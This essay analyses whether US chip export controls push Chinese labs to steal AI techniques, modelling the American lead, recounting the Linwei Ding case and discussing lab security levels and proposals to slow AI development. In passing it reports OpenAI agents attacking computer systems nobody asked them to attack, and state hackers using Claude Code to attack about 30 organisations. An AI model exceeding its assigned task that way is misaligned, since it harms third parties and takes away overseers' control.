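A record of failed experiments may be most valuable to a lab that can run few experiments of its own. Tadepalli notes that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. Results from another lab's failed experiments can partly replace the tests they can't run.

Suppose an American lab and a Chinese lab are considering the same 120 ideas, of which six work. The American lab can test 120 ideas a year and finds all six. The Chinese lab can test 20 a year and finds one on average. Now suppose each lab obtains a rival's list of 100 of these ideas that failed. The Chinese lab can test the remaining 20 in a year, so it finds six techniques instead of one. The American lab also needs only 20 tests to find the six and can use its other 100 on new ideas. If 5 percent of those work, it finds 11 techniques instead of six.

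Both labs gain five techniques, but the Chinese lab becomes six times as productive, while the American lab becomes almost twice as productive. If the American lab runs out of promising new ideas, the list is also worth more to the Chinese lab in absolute terms.

The example assumes that an idea that fails at one lab also fails at the other, which is often false. An optimizer might make small models train 1.4 times as fast but have almost no advantage in large ones. An American lab may reject it for that reason, though a lab with smaller training runs could still benefit from it. A scheduling method that achieves nothing on H100s might save a lot of time on chips with slower links. A Chinese lab that trusted the list completely would miss these techniques, so it would need to know why each idea had failed.

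Failures are also hard to protect. An employee who moves to another company can reveal one by saying "we tried that", and nobody could tell afterward that the employee had shared a secret. Failures do stay secret for longer than successes, though, because researchers seldom publish them, whereas a lab may reveal a success in a product.

### How fast secrets lose value

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a method for training a comparable model. Press reports had described an early version of OpenAI's project, called Q*, in November 2023, so the company had been keeping its method secret since before o1-preview's release. A thief who obtained the method in November 2023 could have had a head start of about 14 months on labs that waited for DeepSeek's paper.

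GPT-4's design leaked after a similar delay. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023 without describing its architecture. By that summer, less than a year after training ended, outside analysts were reporting that it was a mixture-of-experts model. Google researchers had published the basic idea years earlier, so the secret was mainly that it worked in a model of this size.

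In both cases, the general idea became public much sooner than the details. A rival who knew that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts still didn't know how to keep such a model's training stable, and DeepSeek's paper didn't describe OpenAI's recipe. A secret made up of many small choices can stay useful for years, although the lab that found it will keep replacing parts of it.

Employees who change jobs can also spread the details. *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* (Brazil, 2025) reports that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had hired 100 employees of its Taiwanese rival TSMC by 2003. TSMC sued SMIC twice for trade secret theft, and SMIC paid millions in settlements. Lohn says that China now recruits AI researchers with generous programs and pressures some to return.

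Chip controls affect how long a secret stays valuable to a Chinese lab. Let h be the chance per month that the lab gets the technique without stealing it, and w the number of months before it can use a stolen technique in a training run. The expected time for which theft gives it an advantage is then about

e^(−hw) / h

Suppose that each month the secret has a 3 percent chance of being revealed by publication, a 3 percent chance by staff moves and a 4 percent chance by the lab's own research. Then the combined monthly rate, h, is 0.10, and the secret lasts ten months on average. If the lab starts a major training run every six months, it waits three months on average to use the secret, and the theft gives it 7.4 months of advantage.

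Now suppose controls leave the lab with a sixth of its rival's research compute, which cuts its research speed to 45 percent in Greenblatt's formula. Its chance of finding the technique on its own falls to 1.8 percent a month, so h is 0.078 and the secret lasts almost 13 months. But if the lab can start a major run only once a year, it waits six months on average before it can use the technique. Its expected advantage is 8.0 months, barely more than before. These probabilities are invented, but the example illustrates why slower discovery doesn't automatically make theft more attractive, since a lab short of chips also takes longer to use what it steals.

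The wait matters less for serving techniques, because a lab can install a faster scheduling program within days, without training a new model.

### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets for Chinese companies was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The Cipher Brief, citing the indictment, reported that the material covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems built from graphics chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

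Within weeks of the first uploads, a Chinese startup offered Ding the job of chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus bonuses and stock. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to train large AI models. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He didn't tell Google about either company, and a colleague scanned his badge at the office to hide his trips to China. Google noticed suspicious uploads in December 2023. Ding resigned that month after booking a one-way ticket to Beijing, and police arrested him in March 2024.

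In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On August 20, the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of espionage because the evidence didn't prove that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The judge upheld the theft conviction and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. In October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the startup investor MiraclePlus and three related funds and companies. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

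Ding began copying files five months before the first chip rule, so the rule can't have prompted him to start. He also took designs for chips and computing systems rather than ways to train a model with less compute. He seems to have wanted to get rich with a startup. Chip controls may have helped him promote it, though. In late 2023, a year after the first rule, he told a talent program in Shanghai that he would help China build computing infrastructure at an international level. A shortage of foreign chips makes such a promise more attractive to investors and officials.

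The case also shows that stolen technology can be hard to use on different hardware. Google designed much of this technology for TPUs, which a startup in Shanghai couldn't buy, so Ding would have had to adapt the software to other chips. There is no public evidence that Zhisuan succeeded.

### Whether the controls have increased theft

Chinese organizations were acquiring foreign technology illegally long before the chip controls of October 2022. Lohn cites the Titan Rain attacks on the American government and defense contractors more than 20 years ago, and Operation Aurora, in which hackers stole intellectual property from American technology companies in 2009. Brazil traces the practice to the Communist Party's smuggling networks of the 1940s. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not support hacking for commercial gain, but Lohn sees little hope today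 that China will hold back. A new case of theft from an AI lab therefore doesn't show that chip controls increase theft, because it could have happened without them.

A rise in the number of cases wouldn't prove much either, because theft might have risen without the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first chip rule, and AI techniques have since become far more valuable to everyone. Competitors may steal them even when both can easily buy chips. In August 2025, for example, the American company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI.

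Comparisons with other industries would help separate the effect of chip controls from a general increase in espionage. Suppose that known Chinese attempts to steal AI techniques tripled after a new rule while attempts against drug companies doubled. A general increase could explain the doubling, and the controls could explain at most the remaining factor of 1.5. Some of that would still reflect the growing value of AI. The Cipher Brief cites testimony by the FBI's former director that the bureau had about 2,000 active investigations into Chinese espionage, but that total covers all industries and motives, so it can't be used to determine whether chip controls increase theft.

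What the thieves look for would be more informative. If a chip shortage drives them, they should concentrate on techniques that save compute or memory, especially ones that work on restricted hardware. Direct evidence would be a message in which a Chinese lab or intelligence officer asks for such a technique because the lab can't get enough chips. Investigators could find such messages on a suspect's phone or in their email, and prosecutors could use them to prove a motive.

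No such evidence is public, including from the known cases of 2025 and 2026. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which hackers working for the Chinese state used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organizations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, which looks more like general espionage than a search for efficient training methods. In March 2026, source code for Claude Code leaked. According to Lohn, the leak revealed a routine that Anthropic used to sabotage models trained on Claude's outputs. But Claude Code is a product for programmers, and its code reveals little about how Anthropic trains models.

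By contrast, smuggling in response to the controls is well documented. Brazil describes it as an old technique that has returned since Washington tightened its rules. In October 2025, a Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty to a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which the controls had made scarce. The scheme received more than $50 million from China, and the smugglers removed Nvidia's labels to get the chips through customs.

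That is what we would expect if companies that can't get legal chips turn first to illegal or rented ones, the closest substitutes. Theft of techniques might increase only when those chips also become hard to get, as they may under the November 2026 rule. Distillation is another substitute, but its use doesn't show that a chip shortage is the motive either, because a lab with plenty of chips would also like to save on training.

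Lohn thinks China's motives for stealing AI were limited until recently and are now getting stronger. The new motives he lists have little to do with chips. The best American models have become useful for cyberattacks, and Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organizations, so China would have to steal it to find out what it can do. American AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which are valuable to any intelligence service.

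He also doubts that China cares as much as American companies do about having the very best model, and thinks it is trying to spread cheap, open models that are good enough for most purposes. China blocks American AI services, and by April 2026 it had not bought any of the chips that the US had recently allowed it to buy. A government desperate for compute would probably have bought them. Chinese labs may still want techniques more than their government does, but they have fewer means of stealing them than a state intelligence service does.

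The lack of public evidence is only weak evidence against an effect. A successful thief leaves few traces, especially if the secret is an explanation short enough to remember, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to announce it. Cases also take years to become public. Prosecutors charged Ding 22 months after his first uploads, and the jury convicted him another 22 months later. If the November 2026 rule leads someone to steal a technique this winter, a case at the same pace would lead to an arrest in late 2028 and a verdict in 2030.

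## Setting chip controls and lab security together

Even if chip controls don't cause theft, they could change how much damage a theft does. To see when they would, suppose American labs have six times as much compute as Chinese labs and methods that are three times as efficient, which makes their effective compute 18 times as large. Suppose also that American effective compute grows 24-fold a year, fourfold from chips and sixfold from better methods. Chinese labs are then where American labs were

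log 18 / log 24 ≈ 0.91 years

ago, so the American lead is 10.9 months.

The sixfold compute gap is close to Rhodium Group's estimate for 2027, and the sixfold growth in efficiency is Ho and colleagues' central estimate. The threefold efficiency gap is a guess, because outsiders don't know how much better the secret American methods are. If every technique leaked as soon as an American lab found it, the efficiency gap would disappear. If looser controls let Chinese labs double their compute, the compute gap would fall to threefold.

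| | American labs keep their techniques secret | All techniques leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold compute gap | 10.9 months | 6.8 months |
| Threefold compute gap | 8.3 months | 4.1 months |

Measured in months, chip controls and lab security each add the same amount to the lead regardless of the other. A complete leak of techniques shortens the lead by about four months whether the controls are tight or loose, and looser controls shorten it by 2.6 months whether or not techniques leak. This is because compute and efficiency multiply each other and the lead depends on the logarithm of the product, so their contributions add up.

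Each policy can still protect against the failure of the other. If the United States needs a lead of at least six months, for example to repair software flaws before Chinese labs have a model that can exploit them, its lead would be long enough after either a complete leak or looser controls, but not after both. If it needs eight months, its lead would still be long enough after looser controls, but not after a leak.

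The calculation assumes that techniques keep leaking. After a single theft, American labs would find new techniques and regain their lead. The calculation also leaves out stolen weights and distillation. Anthropic's Chhabra estimated in July 2026 that American models were six to nine months ahead and could have been 12 to 18 months ahead if Chinese companies hadn't distilled them (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By that estimate, distillation shortens the American lead by more than a complete leak of techniques does in the table, though Anthropic has an interest in a high figure.

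### How each policy changes what the other is worth

A lab with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and finds fewer techniques itself, so it has more to steal. In Greenblatt's formula, a lab with a sixth of its rival's research compute works at 45 percent of the rival's speed, and a lab with a third works at 61 percent. If a sixfold compute gap leads to a threefold efficiency gap, a threefold compute gap would lead to an efficiency gap of only about 2.2 over the same period. A complete leak would then erase 2.9 months of the rival's lead under loose controls and 4.1 months under tight ones, so security matters more when controls are tight. CNAS (2025) expects such an advantage in experiments to reinforce itself.

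If scarcity makes Chinese labs more inventive, security matters less under tight controls, but only to the extent that those labs rediscover techniques American labs already have. Suppose they rediscover secret American techniques with a combined gain of 1.5. The efficiency gap falls from 3 to 2, and a leak of the remaining secrets would shorten the American lead by only 2.6 months. A new Chinese technique with the same gain would shorten the lead by a month and a half, but every American secret would still be worth stealing. DeepSeek's workarounds for the H800's slow links are mostly new techniques.

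Scale-dependent techniques make leaks more damaging when controls are loose, because a thief can use them on more chips. Suppose all the American secrets depended on scale as strongly as the transformer did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. If a Chinese lab doubled its compute, the secrets' combined gain would rise from 3 to about 3.6, and a leak would shorten the American lead by 4.9 months. If the secrets depended on scale only as much as the mixture-of-experts design does, a leak would shorten the lead by 4.4 months.

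The table shows how many months of lead the United States loses in a complete leak under each assumption.

| Assumption | Sixfold compute gap | Threefold compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Fewer chips mean fewer discoveries | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Scarcity leads labs to rediscover secrets | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Secrets depend on scale as much as the transformer | 4.1 | 4.9 |

The effect of fewer discoveries is probably the strongest of the three. Most secrets probably depend less on scale than the transformer does, and the best example of invention caused by the controls involves techniques that American labs didn't need. Tight controls therefore probably make security somewhat more valuable, though that judgment depends on Greenblatt's rough exponents. None of the interactions changes the harm from a leak by more than about a month and a half, so a leak does serious harm under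 either chip policy.

### Compute scenarios to 2030

It is uncertain how tight the controls will be. Rhodium Group compares strict enforcement with a transactional policy, in which the Trump administration lets Chinese companies rent American compute but steers them to the big American cloud companies. Under the transactional policy, the compute gap peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and falls to fivefold by 2030, or to threefold if China also succeeds in expanding its own chip production. Under strict enforcement, the gap in 2027 is 12-fold, the same gap Chinese labs would face without rented, smuggled or licensed American chips.

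The next table applies these gaps to the baseline, with the same threefold efficiency gap and 24-fold yearly growth.

| Policy and Chinese chip production | Compute gap | Lead if techniques stay secret | Lead if all techniques leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, 2027 | 7 | 11.5 months | 7.3 months |
| Strict, 2027 | 12 | 13.5 months | 9.4 months |
| Transactional, 2030, slow growth | 5 | 10.2 months | 6.1 months |
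| Transactional, 2030, fast growth | 3 | 8.3 months | 4.1 months |
| Strict, 2030, slow growth | 17 | 14.8 months | 10.7 months |
| Strict, 2030, fast growth | 5 | 10.2 months | 6.1 months |

If Chinese chip production grows slowly, strict enforcement adds 4.6 months to the lead in 2030, about as much as keeping every technique secret. If production grows fast, it adds only 1.9 months, less than half as much as secrecy. The case for lab security therefore depends less than the case for strict enforcement on how many chips Huawei and its suppliers can make.

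Strict enforcement looks worse if the controls themselves cause Chinese chip production to grow fast. The compute gap in 2030 is fivefold both under strict enforcement with fast growth and under a transactional policy with slow growth. Strict enforcement would then have gained the United States two months of lead in 2027 and nothing in 2030.

These figures depend on American effective compute still growing 24-fold a year in 2030. If growth slowed to 12-fold, every lead in the table would be 28 percent longer, because Chinese labs would take longer to close the same gap. The compute gaps are also between the two countries as a whole, and the gap between their leading labs is smaller.

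### Tightening both, selling chips or relying on security

Anthropic and many members of Congress want both tighter chip controls and stronger protection for American models. In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic asked for more money for enforcement, limits on foreign data centers, and a law stating clearly that distillation attacks are illegal. It also wanted American labs to share information about such attacks with one another and with the government. Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to help against distillation as well, because a lab needs a minimum amount of compute to use what it extracts.

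The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, recommended a similar combination in 2026. Several bills would carry it out:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would require a license to export advanced AI chips to countries of concern.
- The SCALE Act would tie export limits to what China can produce itself, so American companies couldn't sell chips for which China has no large-scale alternative.
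- The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control cloud access in the same way as exports.
- The MATCH Act would extend controls on the most important chipmaking tools to all of China and restrict the servicing of tools already there.

The committee also wants BIS and the Justice Department to treat extracting capabilities from American models as industrial espionage, with penalties severe enough to deter it. This would help against distillation, which leaves records of accounts and requests, but would do less to protect a technique that an employee can explain in conversation.

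Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He has long warned that the controls may speed up China's development of its own high-end chips and push it to build supply chains that later controls can't reach. These drawbacks matter more if AI takes a decade or longer to change the balance of power, which he expects based on the history of electricity and other general-purpose technologies. He also thinks tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on AI safety, though he accepts that they may still be worth it. Anthropic answers that Beijing started its big chip programs years before the controls, and that there is little evidence of a serious challenge from those programs. Ding's argument is also weaker if AI research is speeding up as much as METR found at Anthropic,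 because the next few years then matter more.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others would rather sell chips to keep China dependent on American technology. Rhodium Group describes this as a bet that dependence will give Washington leverage. The Trump administration has moved partly in this direction by allowing conditional sales to approved Chinese customers and taking a share of the revenue. According to The Cipher Brief, critics fear that American companies would be financing the Chinese AI meant to replace their own.

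Selling chips to China gives Washington leverage only if China lets itself become dependent on them. The House committee quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who said China imports chips "to catch up better". The committee reports that Chinese companies use domestic chips for simpler work and want H200s for their frontier models. Beijing can therefore take the chips it needs most while giving Huawei enough customers to grow. Renting out chips gives Washington more leverage than selling them, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer but can't take back a chip already in China.

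The committee cites reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach leading Chinese companies. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic. If these chips were added to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress projected for the end of 2026, Chinese compute would rise by about 9 percent, and the baseline lead would shrink by only ten days. The effect on a single lab could be much greater. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have approval to buy H200s, and if they split the chips equally, each would get more computing power than Huawei's Horinger campus is estimated to have.

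Others put more weight on security because the controls leak. American Action Forum, a policy institute, points out that officials can't track chips effectively at scale, buyers can hide behind subsidiaries and intermediaries, and allies have often had looser rules. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s.

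Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can acquire most of it overnight through distillation, stolen weights or copied techniques. He says the frontier labs are not on track to withstand a state attacker and would probably need help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to provide that help, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

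But lab security can't replace chip controls entirely. If China had as much compute as the United States, a threefold efficiency gap would give American labs a lead of only 4.1 months, even if no techniques leaked. Compute is also easier to restrict than knowledge, which is partly why Chhabra told senators in December 2025 that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could catch up.

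### Protecting ideas

The best-known security standard for AI labs, from a 2024 RAND report, was written to protect model weights. The report identified 38 ways to attack weights and defined five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A lab at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can stop criminal groups or disloyal employees, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines level 5 as security that should plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers.

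Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted these levels to techniques and found 44 kinds of attack. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. A lab decides which technique it wants to protect and from whom, and the framework describes the security that lab would probably need, without recommending one level for every lab.

One of the best protections for model weights depends on their size. If a lab limits the data leaving its servers to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to copy the one-terabyte weights file of a trillion-parameter model, which gives the lab time to notice. The limit wouldn't protect a technique, because a page describing one takes up only about 3 kilobytes. A visitor could also read the page off a screen.

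The number of people who know a secret matters just as much. Suppose each of them independently has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that it stays secret for the year is 37 percent if 1,000 people know it and 95 percent if only 50 do. Limiting how many people know each secret can therefore help more than any improvement in network security, but this is hard to do for techniques that researchers use every day.

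The measures at the lower security levels are close to ordinary good practice, and most frontier labs may already follow them, according to RAND. The expensive measures are the isolation and vetting needed to stop a determined state.

Strict secrecy slows research, and the baseline gives a rough idea of how much slowdown is worthwhile. Suppose security makes American labs improve their methods 10 percent more slowly on a logarithmic scale, in line with Aschenbrenner's hypothetical figure, while Chinese labs keep their current pace. The United States loses about 0.7 months of its lead every year, and after six years it has lost as much as it would have from a complete leak. If research slows by 25 percent, that takes only two and a half years. If the security measures stop only half the leakage, both periods are halved. Very strict secrecy therefore makes most sense for a short, critical period.

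Vetting could cause much of the slowdown by excluding foreign researchers. Under Greenblatt's formula, a lab that lost a fifth of its researchers would make progress about 12 percent more slowly. Vetting could also cause leaks, because some of those researchers might join Chinese labs and take what they know with them.

Secrecy also stops American labs from learning from one another, so three labs might each spend months finding the same technique. According to Asia Society, critics of broad technology restrictions already worry about splitting up global research networks. Secrecy inside labs would split them further. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for data center standards that interfere with work as little as possible, but that may be harder to achieve with limits on what researchers can discuss.

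### How much room the lead leaves for slowing down

In September 2026, the size of the American lead became part of a debate about whether to slow AI development. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that companies in democracies coordinate, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

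Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He therefore wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, remote access, distillation and the theft of weights, as Parekh (2026) explains in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. He expects the window for slowing down to last three to five years. Leaked techniques would shorten it, as stolen weights would.

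In the baseline, American labs that kept their secrets could fall 10.9 months behind their normal schedule before Chinese labs caught up. Spread over four years, that delay would let them work at 77 percent of full speed. With looser controls and a complete leak, they could fall only 4.1 months behind and would have to work at 91 percent. They could go somewhat slower if Chinese labs rely on American models and methods, because the Chinese labs would then slow down too.

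Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The baseline lead is too short to provide even one extra year. Of the Rhodium scenarios, only strict enforcement would provide that much time, and in 2030 it would do so only if Chinese chip production also grew slowly. Anthropic's goal of a 12-to-24-month lead would be enough, but reaching it requires closing most of the routes by which Chinese labs now get American chips and capabilities.

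Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any plausible American lead allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. So he too would want something like chip controls, but as a fallback.

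Amodei's later proposals are more modest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. Lifland's modeling suggests that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Even the worst case in the baseline, a lead of 4.1 months, is longer than the two-month delay, but the delay in automating office work could use up the whole lead.

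Both essays support both cooperation with China on safety and firm export controls. Chinese commentators see a contradiction, and one objected that Amodei accepts the need for cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. China's commerce ministry called the September essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

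Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress in order to get a mutual slowdown. The United States could then trade away its chip controls, whereas Amodei wants to keep them during negotiations. Such a trade would be risky if China could secretly break the agreement, because looser controls would leave American labs with a smaller lead to fall back on. Good security would also matter more with a smaller lead.

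Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that a lead measured in months matters much, because a slightly better model gives a country no military advantage unless the country also has the factories, energy and trained people to use it. He also warns that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time, and provoke it to act against Taiwan or American AI companies. If so, combining strict controls with strict security would create the greatest danger, because it would produce the largest lead.

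Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic wants to help set the pace of a race it is winning, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, opposes the slowdown because it would help China.

Parrack thinks the United States can slow down because its main advantage is compute rather than a few months' lead in research. With the nine-to-one national compute gap he uses, if China used half of its compute for research, the United States could match that amount and still have 17 times as much as China left for running AI systems. With a gap of three to one, it would have only five times as much. His argument therefore relies on chip controls even more than Amodei's does.

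Parrack also thinks slower development would give labs time to improve their security, which makes the lead more reliable. Outside evaluators complicate security because they need to see how a company trains its models to check whether it is keeping its promises, so more people will know its methods. Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, but Anthropic can redact them for security and commercial reasons. The evaluators would need the same vetting as the lab's own researchers, or a foreign intelligence service could target them instead.
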